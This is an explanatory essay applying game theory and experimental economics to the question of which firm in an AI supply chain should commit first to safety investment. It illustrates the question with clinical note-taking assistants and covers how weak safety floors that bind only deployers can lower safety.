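# Who Commits First to Safety in the AI Supply Chain: Compute Providers, Developers and Deployers

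## The firms, their decisions and what it means to move first

An AI supply chain is the set of firms whose work goes into one AI product. A *compute provider* supplies the chips or cloud capacity on which other firms train and run models. A *developer* trains a general-purpose model, one that can serve many uses. A *deployer* adapts such a model to a particular use and offers or operates the finished product. Each can make a *safety investment*, meaning money or effort that makes harm from the product less likely or less severe. How much a firm finds worth investing depends on what the others have invested or seem likely to invest, so the order in which they commit can change how safe the product is.

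### One product and the firms behind it

An assistant that writes medical notes, for example, uses a microphone to pick up the consultation, software to turn the speech into text, and a language model to draft a summary, a referral letter or an entry in the patient's record. The company that sells the assistant to clinics can rent a developer's model, which runs on a compute provider's machines, so it doesn't need its own model or data centre. The errors to worry about are mostly mundane. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for organisations that adopt such tools, warns of notes that leave out critical information or record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

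The compute provider is the firm furthest from the patient. Its safety work consists mainly of protecting models and data from theft and services from attack, and of checking who its customers are and what they use large amounts of computing power for. This work does not improve the content of medical notes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making such tasks a legal obligation.

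The developer selects training data, trains the model to avoid harmful behaviour and tests the result. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, measures this kind of investment by the number of examples a firm collects or generates for safety training. More examples reduce the frequency of accidents such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. The paper models lower-impact errors like this one, not catastrophic risks. A developer's safety training benefits every product built on the model, while a deployer's benefits only its own product, although Tsoy assumes that each of the deployer's examples fits the task better.

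For the deployer, safety investment means further training on material from its own field, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, monitoring, and human review. Dragon Copilot, a real notes assistant for clinicians, has most of these by Microsoft's own account. Microsoft (2025) advertised fine-tuned AI (a model trained further for a particular use) and safeguards adapted to healthcare when it announced the product. Its documentation describes a filter that blocks violent, sexual and other disallowed content, and Microsoft reports that a nurse-led team checks new kinds of nursing documentation before they go into wide use.

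In practice two organisations often share the deployer's role. Under the English guidance, the supplier of a notes assistant must complete the documents of one clinical safety standard, and the hospital or practice that adopts it must complete those of another: a safety case (a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough to use), a hazard log and a monitoring plan. Clinicians must review and approve the assistant's output before anyone acts on it. The hospital must also collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study with funding from Microsoft, likewise allows for several deployers in one chain. It also notes that the terms can be confusing, because the EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for the organisation that puts a system to use and "provider" for the developer.

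The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, groups firms slightly differently again in its official guidance. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidance addresses suppliers of inputs (including cloud and compute providers), companies that help design, develop, deploy and monitor AI systems, and companies that build AI into their own operations or products. The seller of a notes assistant could plausibly belong to either of the last two groups.

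Some large firms fill two or three of the roles. Microsoft, for example, both deploys Dragon Copilot and provides its compute through Azure, its cloud business. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that some leading AI firms managed their own data centres or had exclusive partnerships with data centre operators. When the same management sets the budgets for both roles, which one commits first is largely a matter of internal planning. The question arises again when the firm deals with an outsider, such as a hospital or a rival that rents its model.

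### Spending on safety and deciding to release

Deciding how much to spend on safety is different from deciding whether and when to release or adopt a product. A developer can test a model heavily and still release it early, and a hospital can decline to buy a product without spending anything on safety.

The notes assistants show the difference between deciding whether to adopt a tool and deciding how much to spend on its safety. According to SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent general practitioners, NHS England told practices in June 2025 not to use tools that fell short of its standards. This instruction covered adoption and set no safety budget for anyone, though a supplier that wanted the sale would have to spend enough to comply. Adoption can also happen in stages. NHS England allows pilots of up to four months, during which the supplier must still meet its obligations.

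Formal models also let firms decline to take part. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), either the developer or the deployer can abstain, in which case both earn nothing. This limits how much of the cost of safety one firm can leave to the other, because a deployer that expects a loss will abstain.

### Order means what others can see and rely on

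In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, a firm moves first only if it acts earlier and the other firm knows what it chose before making its own decision. In ordinary speech, the firm only has to act earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. Even if one settles its plan months before the other, they have moved simultaneously if neither knows the other's plan when it decides.

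A *first mover* is a firm that makes a choice another firm sees before making its own. The firm that chooses after seeing it is the *follower*. Suppose a developer finishes testing its model in March and a deployer decides in June how many clinicians to pay to review notes. If the deployer can't find out how thorough the testing was, it has to guess, just as it would if both had decided at the same time, so the developer isn't a first mover even though it chose earlier.

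Moving first requires *commitment* as well as visibility. The choice must be hard or impossible to reverse, so that others can rely on it. A developer that can still patch its model has only partly committed. It cannot recover the money it spent on training, but it can change the model's behaviour after the deployer has built a product on it. An update may remove a fault or introduce one that the deployer's tests never covered.

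A deployer can move before a model exists. If a large buyer publishes its purchase conditions and refuses to relax them, developers can plan for them before they start training. NHS England has taken a step in this direction with a procurement notice that set out what suppliers of notes assistants must have to join a national registry: accreditation as a class 1 medical device, a current assessment against the service's criteria for digital technology, and evidence of benefit in the proposed care setting. The registry has been available since January 2026.

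This is a real first move, but a weak one. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that the entries are complete. The conditions bind the companies that sell assistants, so they affect how a developer trains its models only if those companies pass the requirements on to the developer. The conditions can also change. NHS England published the first version of its guidance in April 2025 and the third in July 2026. A developer that plans a model over a year or more may reasonably doubt that today's conditions will still apply when the model is ready to sell.

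### Working backwards from the last choice

Game theorists predict what firms will do by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no firm can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for every firm, because they might all do better if they changed their choices together.

When the parties move one after another and each sees the earlier moves, the standard method is *backward induction*. The analyst first works out what the last mover would choose in every situation it might face, then solves the earlier mover's choice, assuming that mover knows how the last mover would respond.

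The numbers in this example are invented. A developer chooses between basic and thorough safety training for its model. A deployer that uses the model in a notes assistant for clinics sees that choice, then chooses between a light and a thorough review of the product. For each firm, the thorough option costs 4 and the other costs nothing. Clinics pay more for a safer assistant, and the two firms split the payment equally.

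| Developer's training | Deployer's review | Clinics pay | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Light | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Basic | Thorough | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Thorough | Light | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Thorough | Thorough | 26 | 9 | 9 |

If the developer did only basic training, the deployer earns 6 from a thorough review and 4 from a light one, so it reviews thoroughly. If the developer trained thoroughly, the deployer earns 9 from a thorough review and 10 from a light one, so it reviews lightly. The developer can work this out in advance. It will earn 10 from basic training, because the deployer will make up for the gap, and 6 from thorough training. It therefore chooses basic training and leaves the deployer to pay for the thorough review.

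The deployer might threaten to skip the thorough review unless the developer trains its model properly. If the developer believed the threat, it would work, since basic training would then give the developer a payoff of 4 rather than 10. But once the basic model has arrived, carrying out the threat would lower the deployer's payoff by 2, and the developer knows that. Backward induction rules out such threats. The deployer would have to commit beforehand, for instance by visibly signing a contract for a small review team that it could not later enlarge. It would then be the first mover, and the developer would do the thorough work.

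Both formal models of AI safety investment mentioned above use this method, and in both the developer invests before the deployer. Tsoy's model has four stages: the developer's investment, bargaining over fees, the deployers' investments, and the deployers' competition for customers. Tsoy solves these stages in reverse order.

The safety investments in the table are also what economists call *substitutes*, meaning that one party's investment makes another's less worthwhile. A thorough review costs 4 and adds 6 to the deployer's income after basic training, but only 3 after thorough training. Investments are *complements* when one party's makes another's more worthwhile. For example, a deployer's careful error reports and a developer's team that can act on them each make the other more valuable. *Free riding* means spending less because another party's spending also protects you, as the developer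 does in the table's example.

All this assumes that the deployer can tell basic training from thorough training, which it often cannot. *Hidden effort* is safety investment that the other party cannot observe, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. This problem can arise anywhere in the chain. Heim and colleagues note that even a compute provider, whose machines run the work, needs access to a developer's code and data to confirm that the developer carried out a particular safety evaluation.

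*Hidden knowledge*, which economists call adverse selection, concerns facts about a product's risk or a party's costs that only one side knows. Reed and colleagues describe it at both ends of the chain. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use them. The eventual users know how they use the product but may never hear of the failures, most likely because firms upstream keep such information confidential. The same study mentions risks that arise only when several firms' components interact. These are harder to address because nobody in the chain knows of them until the product is in use, so disclosure rules cannot reveal them before then.

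### Who should commit first, and by what measure

Whether the compute provider, the developer or the deployer should commit first depends on what counts as a good result. The result can be judged by the safety of the final product, the cost of reaching a given level of safety, or the parties' profits, taken together or one by one. Cost matters because a firm can nearly always buy a little more safety at a price that no clinic would pay. Laufer and colleagues report the final product's safety and each firm's profit. Tsoy compares the safety investment that the market produces with the level that would maximise the industry's profit and the level that would maximise market welfare, which also takes consumers into account.

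Profits reflect only part of the harm a product causes. In the example, an injury to a patient reduces profits only to the extent that clinics foresee it and pay less for the product. Fines, lawsuits and lost reputation can make profits reflect more of the harm, but not the harm from an error in a patient's record that nobody traces.

The measures can also favor different orders. In the table, the two firms together earn the most, 18, when both do thorough work, which also makes the product safest. Neither order produces this outcome, because whichever firm moves first earns more by leaving the work to the other. Now suppose that a thorough review costs the deployer 5 instead of 4, and that thorough training alone makes the assistant as safe as thorough review alone. If the developer moves first, it will still choose basic training, and the deployer will still review thoroughly, because doing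 so earns it 5 rather than 4. If the deployer commits first to a light review, the developer will train thoroughly at a cost of 4. The assistant is equally safe under both orders, but the work costs less when the deployer goes first. The developer has a strong reason to resist that order, because its profit would drop from 10 to 6.

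## When the order of safety investment changes the result

In the notes-assistant example, whichever firm moved first did the minimum and left the thorough work to the other, because the two firms' investments were substitutes. When the follower cuts back in response to a larger investment by the first mover, the first mover has a reason to hold back. With other kinds of safety work, the follower responds by investing more, which gives the first mover a reason to invest more than it otherwise would. If the follower doesn't react at all, the first mover invests the same amount as it would have without moving first.

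Four small models make this precise. In each, a developer invests x, a deployer invests y, and both gain equally from a safer product, for instance because clinics pay more for it. Each further unit of investment costs a firm more than the last. The formulas are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

| Case | Each firm gains | Each firm pays | Simultaneous choice | Developer first | Best joint choice |
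|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | S − S²/2, where S = x + y | Half the square of its own investment | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.200 and 0.400 | 0.400 and 0.400 |
| Complements | (x + y)/2 + xy/2 | The square of its own investment | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.429 and 0.357 | 1 and 1 |
| Weakest link | S − S²/2, where S is the smaller of x and y | Half the square of its own investment | Any equal pair from 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
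| Separable returns | (x + y)/2 | The square of its own investment | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Each of the last three columns gives the developer's investment and then the deployer's. The best joint choice is the pair of investments that maximises the two firms' combined profit, which does not include any harm to patients that neither firm pays for.

### Substitutes: the first mover holds back

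When the investments are substitutes, the product's safety S is simply x + y. A little more safety is worth 1 − S to each firm, which is a lot when the product is unsafe and nothing once S reaches 1. The developer pays x²/2, so a little more investment costs it x. It keeps investing until the extra cost equals the extra gain:

x = 1 − S = 1 − x − y, so x = (1 − y)/2.

The deployer reasons the same way and chooses y = (1 − x)/2. If neither firm sees the other's choice, both conditions hold only when each invests 1/3, and safety is 0.667.

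Now suppose the developer commits first. It knows that the deployer will respond with (1 − x)/2, so every unit the developer adds leads the deployer to remove half a unit. Safety is then x + (1 − x)/2, or (1 + x)/2. Because an extra unit from the developer raises safety by only half a unit, it is worth (1 − S)/2 to the developer instead of 1 − S. Setting that equal to the extra cost gives

(1 − x)/4 = x, so x = 0.2.

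The deployer responds with 0.4, and safety falls to 0.600. Since the two firms are identical, the result is the same if the deployer goes first, with the roles reversed.

If the two firms chose jointly, they would count the gain to both of them, which is 2(1 − S). Each would invest until x = 2(1 − 2x), so each would invest 0.4 and safety would be 0.8. Simultaneous choice produces less safety because each firm ignores the benefit of its work to the other, and choosing in turn reduces it further.

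The gap is hard to close because a developer that can commit to a low investment gains nothing by agreeing to the best joint plan. The developer earns 0.40 either way, while the deployer earns 0.34 when the developer goes first and 0.40 under the joint plan. The deployer would therefore have to pay the developer to agree. If they choose simultaneously, each firm earns 0.389. When the developer goes first, the firms also spend 0.10 to reach safety of 0.6, which would have cost 0.09 if they had split the investment equally.

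In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian studies a starker version of this problem, with teams of programmers and system administrators in mind. The probability that a system works depends on the sum of two parties' efforts. Each party receives some value if the system works and bears a constant cost per unit of effort. Because this cost does not rise with effort, each party has a single target for total effort and adds only what is needed to reach it. When both choose at the same time, the party with the higher ratio of value to cost supplies all the effort.

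If the low-ratio party moves first, it does nothing and the outcome is the same as under simultaneous choice. If the high-ratio party moves first, it can either do all the work itself or commit to doing none and accept the lower reliability that the other party will then provide. It prefers to do none when the two parties' targets are close together. Varian concludes that sequential choice never gives more reliability than simultaneous choice. If the parties must move in turn, anyone who wants the most secure system should have the low-ratio party go first.

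This advice partly holds when costs rise, as they do in the substitutes model above. Suppose the deployer gains half as much from safety as the developer does. Safety is then 0.600 if the two firms choose simultaneously, 0.556 if the deployer goes first and 0.538 if the developer does. Both orders now reduce safety, but it is still better for the firm with less at stake to lead, because that firm would have invested little anyway and has less effort to withhold.

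All of this assumes that each party knows how much the others value safety. Without that knowledge, an early contributor can't be sure that anyone will make up the shortfall if it contributes less. Sequential choice may then raise the expected total contribution, according to *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011).

Substitution is most extreme when only the larger investment counts, which economists call the best-shot case. For example, if two filters block exactly the same content, the weaker one adds nothing. With the gains and costs of the substitutes model, one firm invests 0.5 in equilibrium and the other invests nothing. If the firms choose simultaneously, each may hope the other will pay, and they can end up with two filters or none. If the developer moves first, it invests nothing and the deployer provides the filter. For identical firms,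 the order determines which one pays but doesn't change the equilibrium level of safety.

### Complements: the first mover does more

In the complements model, the term xy/2 makes each firm's investment more valuable when the other invests more. The developer's marginal benefit from investing is (1 + y)/2 and its marginal cost is 2x, so it chooses x = (1 + y)/4. Likewise, the deployer chooses y = (1 + x)/4. When they choose simultaneously, both invest 1/3, as in the substitutes model.

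When the developer goes first, each unit it adds draws a further quarter of a unit from the deployer. The developer counts this response as part of the return on its own investment. The direct return is (1 + y)/2, and the deployer's response adds a quarter of (1 + x)/2. After substituting the deployer's choice for y, the developer's condition becomes

1/2 + (1 + x)/4 = 2x, so x = 3/7, or 0.429.

The deployer then invests 0.357. Both firms invest more than they would have if they had chosen simultaneously. The developer's profit rises from 0.278 to 0.286, and the deployer's from 0.278 to 0.342.

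The follower gains most because it benefits from the developer's extra spending without paying for it, so each firm would prefer the other to lead. With complements, both may therefore wait, whereas with substitutes a firm may rush to commit to a low investment. Leadership also closes only a small part of the gap between 0.333 and the best joint choice, which is an investment of 1 from each firm.

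### The weakest link and separable returns

Sometimes the smaller investment determines how safe the product is. If an attacker can steal patients' records through either of two firms' systems, strong protection at one firm does little good when the other's is poor. Varian takes this weakest-link rule and the best-shot rule from a 1983 article by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. According to Varian's summary, Hirshleifer found that weakest-link situations have a range of equilibria. In each, everyone contributes the same amount, anywhere from zero to a maximum that one party's preferences determine.

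The numbers in the table give such a range. A firm that expects the other to match its investment x earns x − x², which is largest at 0.5. Below that level, neither firm wants to deviate from what the other invests, because investing more would be wasted and investing less would make the product less safe. If both invest 0.5, each earns 0.25. If both invest 0.2, each earns only 0.16, but neither can do better by changing its investment alone. Both can even stay at zero, because each expects the other to invest nothing.

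If the developer moves first and invests 0.5, the deployer sees this rather than having to guess, and matches it, so no worse equilibrium remains. Varian finds the same in his model. When the parties move in turn, the only equilibrium is the most secure of those possible when they choose simultaneously.

However, committing first cannot make up for a partner that cares less about safety or has higher costs. If the deployer's costs double, it will not invest more than 1/3, so the developer stops there too, whichever firm leads. The best joint choice would now be 0.4 each. Varian shows that when parties' costs differ, adding more parties tends to make a system less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because the highest cost determines the result. Reliability tends to rise with more parties under the total-effort rule, where the lowest cost determines the result.

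With separable returns, each firm's investment is worth the same whatever the other does. The last row of the table shows this case, using the complements model without the term xy/2. An extra unit is always worth 1/2 to the firm that provides it and costs 2x, so each firm invests 0.25 whether they choose simultaneously or in either order. Both still invest too little, since their combined payoff is highest when each invests 0.5. Evidence that firms in a supply chain underinvest in safety is therefore not evidence that a different order would help.

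### How people behave when the order changes

Economists have tested these predictions by paying people to play the games. *What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) reports an experiment with 126 students from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin. A computer paired each student with a different person in each of 14 rounds. Both players could buy units at 10 cents each, and every unit raised the earnings of both. A self-interested player acting alone would buy nine units in one role (Red) and eight in the other (Blue).

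Varian's reasoning gives different predictions for the two orders. If Red and Blue choose at the same time, Red should buy all nine units and earn 35 cents, while Blue earns $1.25. If Red goes first, Red should buy none and leave Blue to buy eight, so Red earns $1.14 and Blue earns 35 cents.

The students did neither. When both players chose at the same time, Red bought 4.4 units on average and Blue 4.1, and only 1% of pairs reached the predicted outcome in the last five rounds. When Red went first, 17% did. In those games Red bought 3.1 units on average and Blue 4.0, a difference that was not statistically significant.

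The main reason was that followers refused to be exploited. When Red bought nothing, Blue also bought nothing 31% of the time, giving up 35 cents to deny Red $1.14. A first mover could therefore earn more on average by buying some units than by buying none. Generous first moves did little to make followers buy more. In the rare cases where Red bought eight or more units, the median follower bought none.

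Andreoni and colleagues also ran a best-shot version in which only the larger purchase counted. The predicted outcome was again that Red would buy nothing and Blue would buy eight, and this time 61% of pairs reached it in the last five rounds. When the first mover bought nothing, the follower also bought nothing only 11% of the time. The researchers argue that people judge a selfish choice by the alternatives. When purchases add up, Red could have shared the work, but in the best-shot game the smaller purchase is wasted, so a first mover who buys nothing seems less unfair.

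An earlier experiment gave more support to self-interest. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players move in turn and reported strong confirmation of the theory for the weakest-link, best-shot and ordinary additive rules. The two studies have similar results for best-shot games but not for additive ones, which are closest to the substitutes model.

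The Wisconsin experiment was a weak test of whether order affects the total, because the predictions for the two orders differed by only one unit. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested a much larger predicted difference. They recruited 192 students at the University of Nottingham for six versions of the game. In each of 15 rounds, every student divided 17 tokens between a private account and a shared one. One player in each pair, the high-value player, gained more from the shared account than the other. In three of the versions, theory predicted that the high-value player would contribute 15 tokens if both chose simultaneously, but would free ride if they moved first, leaving the low-value player to contribute 6.

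| Order | Total contribution, predicted | Total contribution, actual | High-value player's points, predicted and actual | Low-value player's points, predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 15 | 14.3 | 1,150 and 1,289 | 1,555 and 1,311 |
| Low-value player first | 15 | 13.3 | 1,150 and 1,293 | 1,555 and 1,269 |
| High-value player first | 6 | 10.2 | 1,340 and 1,203 | 890 and 1,228 |

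As Varian predicts, contributions were significantly lower when the high-value player went first than under either of the other arrangements, but the drop was less than half the predicted size. High-value players also earned less by going first than under the other two arrangements, mainly because both players shared the work more evenly than theory predicts. Each version had only four independent groups of players, so the statistical evidence rests on few observations.

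The high-value player is predicted to gain 190 points by moving first instead of second (1,340 minus 1,150), and the low-value player 665. In theory, then, the low-value player would outbid the other for the right to lead, and that order produces the larger total. Players may also avoid the harmful order without an auction, as they did when they could choose their own timing in the experiment that *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010) describes.

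In the other three versions, Gächter and colleagues made the players so unequal that theory predicted 15 tokens from the high-value player and none from the other, whatever the order. Total contributions were nearly equal in both orders, at about 14 tokens. But each type of player earned more by going second: the high-value player earned 1,321 points rather than 1,164, and the low-value player 1,373 rather than 1,219. When the high-value player led, low-value followers mostly left the contributing to that player, as predicted. Few reciprocated the leader's contribution, which a fairer split would have required.

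These results suggest that a deployer may punish a developer that visibly skimps on safety, and that a developer that invests heavily shouldn't count on the deployer to match it out of goodwill. But the participants were students, and firms may behave differently. A clinic that skipped its own review to punish a careless developer would endanger its patients, so it would more likely refuse to buy. Firms also deal with the same partners for years, which gives them more opportunity to retaliate or build trust than the students had, since both experiments changed the pairs from round to round.

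### Experiments on coordination

Hirshleifer argued that nobody can free ride in a weakest-link game, so everyone has a reason to contribute an efficient amount. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, who study leadership in these games, note that experiments with two players confirmed this.

Larger groups find it harder to coordinate on protection. Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, studied a related problem with 95 undergraduates at the University of Colorado. In the basic version, seven students each started a round with 30 cents and faced a chance of losing 24. Each could pay 4 cents for protection, which worked better the more of the others also bought it. If nobody else bought protection, a student could expect to end the round with 16.9 cents by buying it and 20.4 cents by not buying it. If all six others bought it, those amounts were 24.1 and 23.3 cents. Buying protection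 raised a student's expected earnings only if at least five of the other six also bought it.

Everyone would have been best off if all seven students had bought protection, but they had to choose at the same time. Across this version and two others with subsidies, only about 3% of the first 15 rounds ended in an equilibrium, where either everyone or nobody bought protection. Students reacted to luck as well as to each other. Those who went without protection and suffered a loss were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it in the next round. When Shafran removed the charge for protection and adjusted the risks to keep expected earnings the same, groups reached an equilibrium in 10% of rounds, so part of the difficulty in coordinating came from weighing a certain cost against an uncertain loss.

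By Shafran's figures, all seven students should in theory buy protection if they decide one after another and each sees the earlier choices. If the first six buy it, the last will too, because she can expect to earn 24.1 cents with protection and 23.3 cents without it. The sixth can foresee this and so has a reason to buy protection, since 24.1 cents is the most that anyone can expect to earn in the game. The same reasoning applies to each earlier student, back to the first.

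*Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007) reports experiments in which players could invest to reduce the risk of security breaches or terrorist attacks, but could lose the benefit if others did not invest. Players often failed to coordinate when they decided simultaneously, and did better when the order of moves emerged from their own decisions. Coordination was also more common when a player's own investment could prevent the largest single threat to that player. This suggests that a firm is easier to bring into a shared security effort if its own lapse would hurt it more than another firm's would.

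### Which case fits an AI product

An AI product usually involves several of these cases at once, because its safety depends on several kinds of work. For example, an assistant might sometimes write the wrong dose in a patient's record. The developer can train the model to make fewer such errors, and the deployer can pay people to catch them. An hour of review finds fewer errors when the model makes fewer, so these investments are substitutes, which is the case where early commitment carries the greatest risk.

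Whether safety investments by the developer and deployer are complements or substitutes can depend on how much the developer invests. If the model makes mistakes in almost every note, overwhelmed reviewers may miss many of them. Some basic training by the developer then makes the reviewers' work more useful, so the two investments are complements. Once the model is fairly reliable, further training mostly saves the reviewers work, and the investments become substitutes. A developer's commitment to a decent minimum could therefore encourage the deployer to invest, while a commitment to go far beyond that minimum could discourage it.

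Protection against theft is closer to the weakest-link case. Patients' records may pass through the deployer's software, the developer's systems and the compute provider's machines, and an intruder needs to breach only one of these to steal them. If a compute provider publicly commits to a high security standard, the other firms have a reason to match it, provided they can verify that the provider meets the standard and would otherwise have doubted it. But the commitment doesn't give the firm least concerned about security a reason to go beyond the level it prefers.

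Information about failures is a plausible case of complements. It includes the deployer's error reports and the developer's records of where its AI model tends to go wrong, which help a deployer decide what to test. The model above suggests that each firm would prefer the other to go first. A contract or rule that makes one of them do so could help both, even if it required only a modest investment.

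Other safety tasks hardly affect one another. A compute provider's checks on who rents its machines barely change the value of having a nurse review clinical notes. The order in which the two firms decide should therefore make little difference, unless one company pays for both tasks from a single budget.

A proposal that developers or deployers should commit first is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which safety work they should commit to. For example, a developer might do well to publish its known failures before the deployer plans its tests, but wait to finalize its plans for reducing dosage errors until the deployer has decided how much review it will do.

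### When fine-tuning wears away earlier safety work

All four models assume that the developer's safety investment is still intact when the product reaches its users. A deployer that fine-tunes the AI model may unintentionally break this assumption, because fine-tuning changes the same internal numerical settings that safety training adjusted. The adapted model may write better clinical notes but be less likely to refuse requests it should refuse or to flag doubtful statements. How much of the safety training survives depends on the model, how the developer trained it and what the deployer changes. Fine-tuning doesn't weaken safeguards outside the model, such as a filter on the developer's servers, but the deployer may be able to use the model without them.

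The follower can undo part of the developer's safety work even if the developer never changes its model again, which weakens the developer's commitment.

To include this in the substitutes model, suppose that only half of the developer's investment survives, so that safety is S = x/2 + y, while the gains and costs stay the same. When the two firms choose simultaneously, an extra unit of its own investment is now worth (1 − S)/2 to the developer and still 1 − S to the deployer. The developer therefore invests half as much as the deployer, 0.222 against 0.444, and safety is 0.556.

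If the developer goes first and invests x, the deployer responds with 1/2 − x/4, which makes safety S equal to 1/2 + x/4. An extra unit from the developer now raises safety by only a quarter of a unit, because half of it wears away and the deployer's cutback cancels half of the rest. The developer sets x equal to (1 − S)/4, so it invests 2/17, or 0.118. The deployer invests 0.471, and safety is 0.529.

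| Share of the developer's work that survives | Simultaneous choice | Developer first | Deployer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Half | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.512 |
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In this model, the developer cuts its investment in training from 0.2 to 0.118 instead of raising it to make up for the loss, because each unit of investment achieves less. The deployer invests more, but not enough to compensate.

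The order also matters less when less of the developer's work survives. Letting the developer go first lowers safety by 0.067 when everything survives, by 0.026 when half does, and not at all when nothing does, since the deployer then provides all the safety. When half survives, letting the deployer go first is worse, because a deployer that commits to a low investment leaves a gap that the developer must fill with work that loses half its effect. This agrees with the earlier result that if one firm must lead, it should be the one with less reason to invest.

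A fixed share is a simplification, because a deployer can often influence how much of the developer's safety work survives fine-tuning. It can mix safety examples into its own training data, retest the model after fine-tuning, and reverse changes that did damage. This care is worth more when the developer has done more safety work, so the two are complements. A developer that invests early and visibly therefore gives the deployer a reason to spend less on catching errors, but also a reason to take more care when fine-tuning the model. Which incentive is stronger depends on how much of the developer's work would be lost without that care.

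## A developer first, a deployer second: how a weak rule can lower safety

In the models so far, the firms responded only to each other and to their customers. A law can add a *safety floor*, a minimum level of safety that a named party must meet. Laufer and colleagues show that a floor can *backfire*, meaning that the finished product is less safe than it would have been with no law. This can happen when the developer invests first, the law binds only the deployer, and the floor is slightly below the level of safety that the market already provides. Such a floor can lead the developer to cut its own safety work.

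The paper first appeared in March 2025 and was substantially revised that June. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it on 20 July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), an article for the technology site Gizmodo. Yildirim reports the same two main conclusions as the 2025 revision, that weak rules for deployers alone can backfire and that stricter rules for both firms can benefit everyone.

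The model builds on *Fine-Tuning Games*, a 2024 paper by the same three researchers. In that paper, a developer and a deployer agree how to share revenue, then take turns investing in an AI model's performance. The later paper adds a regulator and investment in safety.

### The order of moves and the payoffs

The simplest version of the game covers safety alone and has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the developer, the deployer or both.
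2. The firms bargain over revenue. The developer's share is δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, and the deployer gets the rest.
3. The developer brings the technology to a safety level of β0.
4. The deployer sees β0 and raises safety to β1, the level of the finished product.
5. The product earns revenue of rβ1, which the firms share as agreed.

Their payoffs are:

Developer: δrβ1 − c0β0²

Deployer: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

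Here r is the market price per unit of safety, and c0 and c1 set the cost of each firm's work. As before, each further unit costs more than the last, and both firms earn nothing if either abstains.

Without a floor, we can solve the game by backward induction, starting with the deployer. Each extra unit of safety earns the deployer (1 − δ)r, so it invests until the cost of one more unit reaches that amount. It therefore adds (1 − δ)r/(2c1), however much the developer has invested. The developer knows that its own choice won't affect this addition, so it invests δr/(2c0).

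Suppose c0, c1 and r are all 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Each firm then contributes 0.25, the product reaches 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. This is the separable-returns case from the previous section.

### A floor that the firms already exceed

Now suppose the law requires the deployer to sell a product with safety of at least 0.49. The firms' product already meets this floor, with safety of 0.50.

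If the developer invests nothing and there is no law, the deployer adds its usual 0.25 and the developer earns 0.125. With the law, the deployer must raise safety from 0 to 0.49 or leave the market. Complying costs it 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it earns 0.0049, barely better than leaving. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, compared with 0.1875 before the law. It therefore does no safety work, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

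In the revised paper, Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's investment to a base camp from which deployers climb. Once the law guarantees that the deployer will reach a certain height, the developer can set up camp lower.

A loss of 0.01 is small, but a weaker floor can do more damage. If the developer invests nothing and the deployer does only enough to comply, the developer earns half the floor, which is more than its original 0.1875 whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor slightly above that point lowers safety by about a quarter.

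The table shows the results of several floors when the firms split revenue equally. The last row is the paper's own example, and the other rows apply its formulas.

| Floor on developer | Floor on deployer | Developer invests | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
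| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The headline of Yildirim's article is therefore broader than the result. A floor of 0.30, though weaker than one of 0.40, changes nothing because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. The floors that lower safety are those a little below current practice. A cautious regulator could easily choose one, for instance by writing down what responsible firms already do and then allowing some leeway.

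Floors above 0.50 cannot lower safety, since any lawful product must be safer than the unregulated one. They can still reduce the deployer's profit to zero, because the developer does only enough to keep the deployer in the market. Laufer and colleagues describe this as squeezing the deployer of its surplus revenue.

Even so, a floor of 1 on the deployer alone makes the product as safe as floors on both firms do. In this example, the reasons to regulate the developer as well are cost and the deployer's survival. The two firms together earn 0.414 when only the deployer has a floor and 0.5 when both do, because the work is cheaper when they divide it equally. A deployer with no profit would also leave the market at the first unexpected expense, leaving no product.

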